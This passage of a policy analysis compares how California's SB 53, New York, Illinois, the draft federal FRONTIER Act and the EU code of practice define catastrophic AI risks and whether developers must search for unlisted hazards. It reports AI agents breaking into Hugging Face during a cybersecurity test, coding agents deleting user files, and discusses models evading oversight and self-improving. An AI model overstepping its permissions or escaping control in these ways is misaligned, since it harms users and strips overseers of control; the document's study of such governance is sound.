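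The word "foreseeable" is also unclear, because the statute doesn't specify who must be able to foresee the risk. A court would probably ask what a reasonable developer could have foreseen, in which case a company couldn't escape its duties by choosing not to look for risks. A model ability that surprised the whole industry would be a harder case, as it would be under the British duty to assess risks.

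California's SB 53 defines the outcomes it covers and lists the only three routes to them that count, but it doesn't name the abilities that would let a model take each route. A model might evade control, for example, because it can copy itself to another computer, detect monitoring software, or talk engineers into giving it passwords. The statute mentions none of these abilities, so the developer has to find them. SB 53 therefore contains something like a duty to identify hazards, but only within those three routes.

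### What the developer writes for itself

Each large frontier developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten matters, each of which leaves much for the developer to decide.

| What the framework must describe | What the developer decides |
|---|---|
| Incorporating national and international standards and industry best practice | Which standards to use and how closely to follow them |
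| Defining and assessing thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk | Which capabilities to test for, and what level is dangerous |
| Applying safeguards in response to those assessments | Which safeguards, and how strong |
| Reviewing assessments and safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively in-house | Who reviews them, and what would stop a release |
| Using third parties to assess risks and safeguards | Whom to invite, and how much to show them |
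| Revisiting and updating the framework | What triggers an update, and when a modified model needs new disclosures |
| Protecting unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up the model, from tampering or theft | How much security to buy |
| Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents | How to detect them |
| Internal governance to make sure all this happens | Who answers for it |
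| Assessing and managing catastrophic risk from in-house use, including a model that gets around oversight | Which in-house uses to examine, and how |

The thresholds come closest to a duty to search, because the company uses them to "identify and assess whether a frontier model has capabilities" that could be catastrophic. A company that published a framework with no thresholds would break the law. But the legislators set no minimum for the thresholds, or for anything else in the table. SB 53 has no equivalent of the British requirement that employers reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, under which a court can decide that an employer stopped too soon. The legislators wrote in the findings that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but no section requires due care. If a company stated in its framework that it would accept a one in ten chance of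 catastrophe, it would not violate SB 53 by running that risk, provided it described its approach honestly and kept to it. It might still lose a lawsuit under other laws, which SB 53 leaves in place.

SB 53 gets its force from requiring developers to "comply with" their own safety frameworks. A safety promise now binds a developer for as long as it stays in the framework, whereas before SB 53 a developer that dropped one risked only embarrassment. The developer can change the framework, but it must publish and justify any material change within 30 days, and it must review the framework every year.

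SB 53 also requires any frontier developer that deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model to publish a transparency report, which covers basics such as the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their framework. They can use no outside evaluators at all, as long as they report that. An existing model card or system card can serve as the report.

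The transparency report isn't due until a developer deploys a model, which means making it available to third parties, so it comes too late to reveal how the company uses a model in-house. Large developers must therefore also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from in-house use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries are confidential and exempt from California's public records law. A company that made no assessment would have nothing to summarise, but it would probably be breaking its own framework, which must cover in-house use.

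Developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

Under SB 53, the penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. A single penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that can incur one. A company can be penalized for failing to publish or send a compliant document, making a false statement, failing to report an incident, or failing to comply with its own framework, but the law doesn't list failing to identify a hazard as a violation. To penalize a company for missing a hazard, the Attorney General would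 have to show that its framework promised a search it didn't make, that a required document was inadequate, or that the company misled people about what it had found.

### Would the developer have to look?

If a developer trains a model that is highly capable in virology, SB 53 requires the developer to look for the risk that the model could help someone build a biological weapon. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes weapons assistance, an engineered virus could easily kill more than 50 people in a single release, and the framework must include thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A developer that left biology out would have a hard time defending its framework as compliant.

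The developer would still largely decide whether its model provides "expert-level assistance". It chooses what the phrase means in practice, and whether to measure it with a written quiz or by watching novices attempt laboratory work with the model's help. It can also argue about the exclusion for public information. Much of what a weapon-maker needs is scattered through published papers, and the model may help by collecting it, correcting it and explaining why the last attempt failed. That help is arguably not "substantially similar" to anything publicly available, but a developer that wanted a favourable result could test only whether the model supplies unpublished facts.

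The statute also lists a model escaping its developer's control. The duty begins before release, because the framework must cover in-house use, including a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". This is the best-drafted part of the statute, since a model that escapes may well do so while only its developer is using it.

Even so, the risk of a model evading control is catastrophic only if the escape could contribute to more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and the developer makes that estimate. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR (August 2026), an independent evaluator, found in "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." that about 700 agents joined the attack. SB 53 would have required a large developer to look for that kind of behaviour beforehand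 if it could foreseeably lead to a catastrophe. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident, which developers must report, only if it causes death or bodily injury, and breaking into a database doesn't. The developer would therefore have to report the break-in only if the agents had deceived it to get around its controls or monitoring, in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk.

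Suppose a popular chatbot tends to agree with whatever its users believe about themselves. Over a year, 60 people in despair talk to it at length, it confirms their hopelessness, and they kill themselves. The deaths exceed SB 53's threshold, but the law does not oblige the developer to look for this hazard. The deaths followed 60 separate conversations, and it would be a stretch to call them a single incident. A lawyer might argue that the incident was the release of one faulty update, but the case would still fall outside the statute's list of routes to harm, because the chatbot did not help with weapons or evade anyone's control. Encouraging suicide is a crime in California, but it is a separate offence from murder, and the statute lists only murder, assault, extortion and theft.

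The omission also affects whistleblowers. SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a substantial danger "resulting from a catastrophic risk", or a violation of the act. An engineer who noticed the pattern of suicides and told the Attorney General would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

California addressed self-harm in a separate 2025 law, SB 243, which requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Legislators passed it after families had publicly blamed chatbots for their children's deaths. Statutory lists of harms usually grow in this way. A law on catastrophes, such as SB 53, can reasonably leave some harms to other laws.

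That answer doesn't work for the model that predicts medicine shortages. If its agents bought up an antibiotic in one afternoon and hundreds of patients died, the deaths would arguably come from a single incident and would far exceed the threshold. But buying medicine isn't theft or a cyberattack, and the agents would be doing what the wholesalers had built them to do, so SB 53 wouldn't require the developer to look for this risk.

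### How SB 1047 became SB 53

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have covered the medicine model but did not become law. The bill, by State Senator Scott Wiener, who also wrote SB 53, would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, crimes that a model might commit with little human oversight, and a general category of other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity. SB 1047 was therefore close to Draft C, the imaginary statute that names a few risks and requires developers to search for others like them. Lawyers would have argued over the word "comparable", but a developer could not have assumed that its duty excluded unlisted ways a model could cause mass death.

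Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September and asked a group of experts for advice. The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, whose leaders came from Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment, published its final report in June 2025. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, under which government would let companies design their own safety practices, because they have most of the technical knowledge, but would make them disclose evidence publicly and let third parties check it. The group cited tobacco companies, which knew far more about the dangers of smoking than they told the public. It also favoured protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents.

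*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, presents the law as a way out of an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench bad policy, but waiting for proof may leave the public exposed. A law that makes companies produce evidence lets legislators act later with better information.

This is a good argument for disclosure, but it doesn't fit well with a closed list. SB 53 requires assessments of catastrophic risk as the statute defines it. These will give California better information about the dangers its legislators already knew about (weapons, autonomous attacks and loss of control), but very little about any they missed. Developers may volunteer more, and the statute encourages disclosures that go beyond industry practice, but it doesn't require them.

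Wiener rewrote SB 53 in July 2025 to follow the Working Group's advice. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that the new bill's focus on transparency was partly a response to the fight over SB 1047, and that it left out some of that bill's most controversial provisions, such as liability for developers. Negotiations before the final vote weakened the "verify" half of the Working Group's phrase more than the "trust" half. An earlier version of SB 53 required large developers to hire independent auditors, but the enacted law requires them only to describe how they use third parties.

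The earlier version also let the Attorney General revise definitions by regulation. The enacted law instead directs California's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the legislature every year, starting by 1 January 2027. Legislators can ignore the recommendations. The department has to consider whether the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" cover the right companies. It doesn't have to consider the definition of "catastrophic risk", so nobody is required to review each year whether the law covers the right hazards.

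The casualty threshold in that definition is a political choice, and companies deserve some warning before their duties change, so there is a reasonable case for not letting officials alter the definition. But the legislature could have kept control of the threshold and let an agency add routes to harm as evidence came in.

### New York and Illinois adopt the same list

New York's legislature first passed a stricter law. The June 2025 version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would have barred developers from releasing models that posed certain risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that the legislature amend it. According to IAPP's *The new frontier*, legislators introduced the amendment in January 2026 and Hochul signed it in March, bringing New York "neatly into alignment with California". An audit requirement was also removed after months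 of negotiations with heavy industry influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, call the remaining differences between the two states' laws minor but meaningful, and consider the convergence more important. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident in New York and 15 days in California. New York also created an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Neither difference requires developers to look for a new kind of hazard.

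Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. Its definitions and thresholds closely track those of California and New York, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that all three laws use the same computing threshold of 10^26 operations. Illinois's main addition is a yearly independent audit, a requirement that California and New York dropped.

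The audit is an improvement because someone outside the company must check that the tests in the framework took place. But the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights reports that auditors confirm that companies comply "with their own standards". If a developer set its threshold for biological risk far too high and tested against it as promised, the auditor would have to report that it had complied. British rail auditors had a similar weakness before the Ladbroke Grove crash. An Illinois auditor also has no reason to raise the self-harm cases or the medicine model, since a framework about catastrophic risk doesn't have to mention them.

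Nearly identical lists in three states are convenient for developers, which can write one framework for all three. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of a wider consensus on published safety frameworks, including similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The drawback is that New York and Illinois, by adopting California's definition, also adopted its omissions. If they had drawn up their own lists, one of them might have covered the gang that attacks a port, and a company operating nationwide would have had to consider that case.

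### Congress revises the list

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, repeats most of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk word for word. It keeps the thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion, the single-incident requirement and all three exclusions. But its weapons item adds cyber weapons and covers any assistance "that is not publicly available", whereas SB 53 covers only expert-level assistance. The item would therefore cover a model that helps a human attacker write new malware.

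The bill also broadens the definition of a critical safety incident to include loss of control even if nobody is hurt. Under that definition, the Hugging Face break-in would probably have been reportable.

The bill's larger departure from state law is in who judges the developer's work. Large developers would need a yearly audit of compliance with their own framework, as in Illinois. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a separate, federally licensed organisation to assess whether their framework and safeguards were adequate. The bill defines adequate safeguards as those that ensure a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. The test is roughly B > p × M, where B is the expected benefit, p is the probability of a catastrophe and M is the size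 of the harm.

This would be the first of these American laws to limit how much risk a developer may leave in place, but the limit is loose. Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, less than the benefits, so the model passes. Even if the developer could halve the risk for $1 million, the definition alone would not require it to. The British test would, because it compares the cost of each precaution with the harm it would prevent.

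Developers and the licensed organisations would still assess only the risks in the definition. The bill would let a Commerce Department official set minimum requirements for frameworks and raise the computing and revenue thresholds that decide which companies the law covers. Only the legislature could add to the list of routes to catastrophe. California's law divides these powers in the same way.

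In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam responded to the Hugging Face break-in by calling for new language on keeping models contained (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). The list of hazards already included a model that evades its developer's control, so he was asking for a more specific rule about a hazard that legislators had named.

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own more capable successors, was a clearer gap. The July bill had no category for it, although the idea was already being discussed. A leading developer's policy blueprint, published in June, proposed a federal centre to measure it (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). In July, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies, including some chief executives and chief scientists, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort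 to build the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. Rep. Whitesides's office presents the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a separate House bill that would have the government track these capabilities, as a direct response to that statement. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Rep. Ro Khanna went further in September with a plan to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. A revised FRONTIER Act added a category for recursive self-improvement in November.

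The new category came four months after the first version, which is quick compared with changes to British factory regulations or OSHA's chemical list. But amending a bill is much easier than amending a law. The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and the new category binds nobody until Congress passes it. The case is also weak evidence about hazards that only a developer's own staff could notice, because staff had published an open letter about this one.

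Self-improvement fits poorly in a list of this kind. The other items describe what a model does during the incident that hurts people, such as attacking a network. Self-improvement happens earlier, and its danger is that a company may end up with a model whose abilities it neither planned nor understands. If the new category keeps the July bill's conditions, a developer will have to connect months of automated research to a single incident with more than 50 casualties, and it could honestly find no connection. A duty to assess the hazard itself, whatever incident it might lead to, would avoid this problem.

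State law partly covers AI self-improvement. SB 53's existing items would cover a model's successor that escaped or helped someone make a nerve agent, and developers must already assess in-house use, where most automated research takes place. But SB 53 doesn't cover a company that hands its research over to models and gradually loses the ability to check their work, if no model evades control. *Trust but Verify* concludes that California will need to respond to the new challenges of self-improvement.

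Congress might act in California's place. According to *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a commentary on the July bill, the bill would override SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, but only on transparency, audits and incident reporting, and with exceptions for general law and the protection of minors. The federal definition would then matter more than any state's does now. It would also control an emergency power to restrict a model over "imminent catastrophic risk", with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office. The medicine model would not qualify for such an order, even with the hospitals already running out.

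## How does the EU code combine a list with a search for other risks?

A company that sold the medicine model in the European Union would have to look for risks that no legislator had named. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", a term the Act defines broadly. (A provider is a company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market.) A code of practice names four systemic risks that providers who sign it must always assess, and sets out a procedure for finding others. This combination closely resembles Draft C.

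### What the AI Act requires

Article 55 of the EU AI Act, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, covers systemic risks from developing, selling or using a model, and the sources of those risks. A systemic risk has three features. It is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It can also spread at scale along the value chain, from the provider to the businesses that build on the model and then to their customers.

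The definition doesn't mention weapons or casualty figures, so a risk to elections or to teenagers' mental health could qualify if it had all three features. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this top group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

Codes of practice supply the detail. Thirteen independent experts wrote the first one, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, published it in July 2025. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the chapter on safety and security in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Signatories may use it to show that they comply with Article 55, but according to the chapter, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A provider that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it has other adequate means of complying.

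The Act originally let the Commission give a code "general validity" throughout the EU, which might have made following the code the only acceptable way to comply. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) removed that power in July 2026. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the Act's obligations and publishes the result.

Legislators therefore chose the outcomes, in very general terms, and experts outside the legislature named four risks. Each company searches for the rest.

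### Who has signed

In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies that make the most advanced models.

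Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright requirements. Meta declined to sign the code, and the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not among the signatories either.

Refusing to sign the code doesn't exempt Meta from Article 55. If Meta offers a model of this class in the EU, it has to assess systemic risks without using the code's list of four risks or its procedure. This is closer to Draft B, but it isn't obviously easier for Meta, which would have to convince the Commission that its own method was adequate.

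### From five types of risk to a shortlist

A signatory must identify two sets of systemic risks: four that the chapter names, and any others that its own search turns up. The four are:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents that the model makes easier or more damaging;
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks that the model makes possible;
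- harmful manipulation, in which the model helps to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

A signatory can't leave out any of the four listed risks, even if its model is very bad at chemistry. It must analyse each risk before it can conclude that the risk is acceptable.

The EU code's list has fewer gaps than California's. Its cyber item applies whether or not people are supervising the model, so it would cover the criminal gang that attacks a port. Its loss-of-control item mentioned self-improvement, and models that create or improve other models, sixteen months before the FRONTIER Act had a category for it.

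For the second set, the signatory first lists candidate risks of five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must draw on a set of examples that includes major accidents, damage to critical infrastructure, public mental health, privacy, economic security, the welfare of animals and other non-humans, and concentration of power.

A signatory must also consider what it knows about its model and similar ones, including serious incidents and near misses, as well as information that isn't tied to any model. The chapter suggests gathering this broader information through methods such as literature reviews, incident databases, expert panels and interviews with ordinary people. The signatory must also consider relevant information from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and from the office's scientific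 panel. European officials can therefore suggest a new candidate risk to every signatory without amending anything, although each signatory still decides whether the risk is systemic.

The next step is to analyse the candidates. The chapter repeats the three features in the Act's definition and calls them "essential characteristics". It adds six "contributing" ones: the risk grows with the model's capabilities, grows with the model's reach, can materialise quickly, can set off other risks, is hard to reverse, or allows a few people to cause disproportionate damage. The chapter doesn't specify how many of the six a risk needs, or how much each counts.

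The signatory also considers the sources of each risk, which engineers would call hazards. The chapter gives a non-exhaustive list of 37 possible sources. Fourteen are capabilities, such as operating autonomously, and ten are propensities, such as colluding with other AI systems. The rest concern the model's setup and surroundings, such as its access to tools or the number of people using it.

The signatory uses this analysis to decide which candidates are systemic risks of its model. It then writes scenarios describing how each of these risks, and each of the four named risks, might occur. The number of scenarios and their level of detail need only be "appropriate".

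After that, the signatory tests the model and estimates the probability and severity of each risk. It then decides whether the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin, under criteria that it has written and justified itself. It may proceed with the model only if they are acceptable.

The code avoids one of Draft C's problems by starting with broad types of risk and listing specific risks afterward. The experts drew the four named risks from those types, so a provider would struggle to argue that a fifth risk has to resemble a weapon or a cyberattack.

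### The medicine model under the code

Suppose the medicine model's developer has signed the code and is preparing to release the model. During the literature review, a member of its risk team reads about antibiotic shortages and adds AI agents hoarding medicines to the list of candidate risks, under public health.

Two of the essential characteristics are easy to establish. If hospitals in several countries ran out of an antibiotic, the effect on the EU market would be significant. The risk would also spread along the value chain, because wholesalers would build their purchasing agents on the model.

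The team might well disagree about whether the risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities. One member could argue that wholesalers have always tried to predict shortages and that ordinary forecasting software could set off the same rush. Another could reply that only this model is accurate enough to lead every agent to the same conclusion on the same afternoon.

The chapter's list of sources helps the second member. It includes forecasting, tool use, poor coordination with other AI systems, interactions between systems, and the number of business users. Several of these items almost describe the hazard.

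The precautionary principle in the chapter's preamble also helps, because signatories who follow it extrapolate current adoption rates when they identify risks. If two wholesalers use the model today and the number doubles every quarter, 32 will use it in a year, and that calculation might be enough to alert the team.

If the team keeps the risk, it writes a scenario, such as one in which thirty-two agents predict the same shortage and by evening have bought the remaining stock in six countries. The team could then run a simulated market with many copies of the model and measure how much stock the copies hoard. For the four named risks, the developer must define measurable tiers of capability, which work like the thresholds in a frontier AI framework. For any other risk, it may use different criteria if tiers don't suit, such as accepting the risk only if each agent has a cap on its purchases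 of essential medicines.

The developer sends the AI Office a model report, normally by the time it releases the model. What the developer has to record about a risk depends heavily on whether it kept that risk.

| Subject | If the developer keeps the risk | If the developer drops the risk |
|---|---|---|
| The search | It describes its identification process in the model report | The same |
| The decision | It describes the risk in the model report and justifies its findings | It keeps track of its "key decisions" and shows them to the AI Office on request |
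| Tests | It reports all relevant results, with at least five random samples from each evaluation | Nothing on this risk |
| Size of the risk | It estimates probability and severity, and compares the risk with and without safeguards | Nothing on this risk |
| Release | It explains in detail why the risk is acceptable, and what would change that conclusion | Nothing on this risk |
| Publication | It publishes a summary of the results, if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks | Nothing on this risk |

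The chapter doesn't expressly require the model report to name each rejected candidate or explain its rejection. A conscientious developer would include this information anyway because it helps the AI Office understand the results, but another could report only that it had considered public health and found no systemic risks beyond the four named ones, keeping its reasons in its own files until an official asked for them. The chapter requires signatories to keep technical documentation for at least ten years, but that rule doesn't clearly cover the record of key decisions.

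A developer may have to reconsider a risk it has dropped. It must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that events have seriously undermined its case for release. The chapter's examples include a near miss and a material change in how customers build the model into their systems. If the agents emptied the shelves in one country for a day and nobody died, the developer would have to reassess a risk it had dismissed. The developer must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions. Each update requires a fresh assessment, though the developer can reuse earlier work that is still appropriate.

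### Where the search can fail

The weakest point in the procedure is that the company decides which of its candidates count as systemic. It could easily exclude a serious harm, such as the popular chatbot confirming its users' despair. Public mental health is one of the examples a signatory must draw on, so this risk should reach the list of candidates. But older and weaker chatbots flatter their users too, so the provider could exclude the risk on the grounds that it isn't specific to the most advanced capabilities. The named risk of harmful manipulation may not cover it either, because that risk involves strategic distortion that targets large populations or powerful people, and this chatbot's flattery isn't strategic.

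The drafters wanted this limit. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they said they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, and they urged the Commission to make clear that the obligations apply only to risks specific to the frontier. The limit sensibly keeps a demanding procedure from spreading to every harm that software can do. But it also lets a provider reject a candidate risk without disputing that people will get hurt.

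Martino Lena (2026) argues more broadly, in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, that providers take positions on what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, but nothing compels them to disclose these positions as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. Dropping a candidate risk is one such choice, and a standard form listing each rejected candidate with a one-sentence explanation would be an easy improvement.

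The law limits the provider's discretion. Article 55 covers systemic risks whether or not a company has identified them, and following the code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. A provider that followed every step and still dropped a real systemic risk could therefore be in breach of the Act. Under the chapter, signatories are also to resolve doubts about its lists of risks in good faith, in light of the probability and severity of harm. These provisions should deter blatant omissions, but in a case as arguable as the medicine model, a provider could drop the risk in good faith.

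The order of the steps creates another difficulty, because most of the testing comes after identification and concerns risks the provider has already identified. The chapter does require open-ended tests that look for unexpected behaviour, but their stated purpose is to understand an identified risk better. Monitoring after release also focuses on identified risks. A provider compiles its list of candidates largely from documents, past incidents and what it already knows about the model, so an unexpected ability to predict shortages might not be on it. Tests for the four named risks could reveal that ability by accident. Article 55 itself is better on this point, because it requires adversarial testing "with a view to identifying" systemic risks as well as mitigating them.

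The four named risks may also take up most of a provider's effort. A safety team must assess them for every model, with measurable tiers, and it can reuse much of the work from one release to the next. Risks beyond those four have no ready-made tests. METR (2025) has published a sample framework for an imaginary developer, drawn mainly from the chapter, which includes a section on identifying risks. The template can save a provider a lot of drafting, but it can't supply the results of a search.

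It is reasonable for most of the effort to go to the four listed risks if they are the largest dangers. The drafters wrote that the degree of scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk. But the search for other risks might shrink to a paragraph that a provider copies from one model report to the next. The code sets no minimum for the time a provider spends on the search, the number of possible risks it considers or the range of people it consults.

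Providers also have a practical reason to keep few additional risks. Compiling candidates is fairly easy, but each risk that a provider keeps needs its own scenarios, up-to-date tests, risk model, estimate, acceptance criteria and monitoring. Keeping four further risks would double the number a provider had to analyse. To reduce this work, the chapter lets smaller companies give less detail and all signatories share testing methods. A provider can also do less if its new model is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed, but it has to repeat the identification step before it can claim this.

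The drafters' main argument for accepting these drawbacks is that AI is developing quickly. They asked signatories to interpret every measure in light of its purpose, so that the chapter would remain "effective, relevant, and future-proof". To avoid relying on companies alone to keep it current, they recommended regular reviews of the chapter, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates in very rare cases. They also wanted the AI Office to set up a foresight unit because, as of July 2025, "it is nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier".

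### Has anyone identified a fifth systemic risk?

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the code could meaningfully improve AI safety if enough companies adopted it. Most of the leading American developers have signed it, so its search for other risks has been tried in practice. The test of that search is whether any of them has used it to identify a systemic risk beyond the four listed in the code.

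Official pages and news coverage of the code give no example of a company finding a new risk. Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI, shortly before enforcement began, outlined how its work on safety, security and transparency fits the code. But a company can match its practices to the code without finding any new risk.

This is weak evidence that the search has produced nothing. A company's own framework or published model report could describe a fifth risk that journalists overlooked. The full reports go to the AI Office, which must treat them as confidential, and the public sees at most a summary. Even if providers have found no fifth risk, that would not prove they searched badly, because they might have looked carefully and found that nothing else met the definition.

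The AI Office is in a much better position to know. It has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026 and sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It could publish how many candidate risks providers have considered, kept and dropped, without naming companies or revealing trade secrets.

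## Who is better placed to name the hazards of AI, developers or legislators?

The EU code's search for other risks rests on the idea that a developer can see dangers in its own model that nobody outside the company would notice. Developers can see some of them. For example, a coding agent asked to "clean the folder" may permanently delete files, and the user can lose weeks of work. OpenAI noticed that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits the user had made while they were working. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company then trained its new model alongside a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, rewarded the model for leaving them alone, and wrote a new test to measure the result.

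No legislature would have listed that hazard. OpenAI found it because its staff could watch the models at work before release. But they don't know what a terrorist would need to build a nuclear bomb and have no special standing to decide whether 60 suicides count as a catastrophe.

### What a developer knows first

Outsiders can't test an unreleased model unless its developer lets them. The developer also has logs of what its agents did, complaints from users, and years of results from earlier models to compare with those from the latest ones. OpenAI's work on cyberattacks is a good example of what a company can do with this access and information.

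OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced ways to exploit software flaws, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to do damage on a large scale or avoid discovery. It tests its models for each skill. Earlier models had each failed at least one test. GPT-5.2-Codex, for instance, wasn't consistent enough. In February 2026 GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, and OpenAI treated it as its first model with "High" capability in cybersecurity, which triggered extra safeguards.

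Even with all this access, OpenAI didn't know whether the model could do what "High" implies, and an outsider would have known far less. OpenAI's simulated computer network had no defenders who might have caught an intruder, and one of the other tests covered only web applications. The company said it was taking precautions because it couldn't rule the capability out.

OpenAI's most capable models then rose from High to the next level, "Critical", in about seven months. On 7 August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical capability in an unreleased model called Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, from tests over the previous few days. By 1 September it had more evidence, and its *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating.

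Companies can also rewrite their own rules much faster than a legislature. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, went through five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. This speed has a drawback, since a company can drop a commitment as quickly as it adds one. The first of those five versions withdrew a promise to reduce the risk from Anthropic's own models to an acceptable level regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic's reason was that if only careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace.

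Coglianese and Crum make a more general case for relying on companies. Regulators write rules by generalising, which works when the things they regulate are fairly stable and cause known problems for known reasons. But AI models differ in their internal design, training data and uses, and small changes in training can drastically change what a model does. The harms also have little in common. Coglianese and Crum discuss a self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona, social media recommendations that a London coroner blamed in part for a 14-year-old girl's suicide, and hiring software that Amazon abandoned because it favoured men. A list of hazards broad enough to cover all three would probably have been too vague to follow.

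The argument that developers are better placed to name hazards is weaker for frontier models than for AI in general. Only a handful of companies make frontier models, and those models resemble one another far more than a self-driving car resembles hiring software, so a legislator could write a sensible list of things that such models might do. How people will use them is much harder to predict, but developers have less of an advantage there, because they don't know what millions of customers will do with their models either.

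### What is easier to see from outside

The hazard in the Arizona crash lay partly outside the software. Coglianese and Crum recount that the car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before it hit her, but couldn't tell whether she was a cyclist, a pedestrian or something else. The person in the driver's seat was there to take over in such a situation, but was allegedly watching television. The company knew its software better than anyone, but Coglianese and Crum suggest that a regulator or outside auditor reviewing its plans might have asked for more tests at night.

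The hazards of a general-purpose model depend mostly on where it is used. The developer of the medicine model may know exactly how well it predicts shortages, but a hospital pharmacist knows how many days of antibiotics are on the shelf, and a health ministry knows which wholesalers supply which hospitals. The hazard is obvious only to someone who understands both the model and the medicine supply.

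Developers can hire outside experts to supply some of the knowledge they lack. OpenAI worked with Gryphon Scientific to write its questions about the unwritten know-how of biological weapons work. SecureBio supplied 350 questions on troubleshooting virology experiments, on which the typical expert scored 22.1% and every model OpenAI tested did better. Without this help, OpenAI would have had trouble writing the questions or judging the answers. But it knew to approach biologists because people had worried about biological weapons for decades, and a developer can't hire experts to test for a hazard that nobody has thought of.

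Legislators generally lack specialist expertise, but they can hold hearings, and people who expect to be hurt by a technology have good reason to attend. Legislators can also list a hazard before it causes a disaster. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which led to SB 53, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) urged policymakers to use modelling, simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries as well as harms that have already happened. Legislators passed SB 53, which covers models that escape their developers' control, before any such escape had killed anyone.

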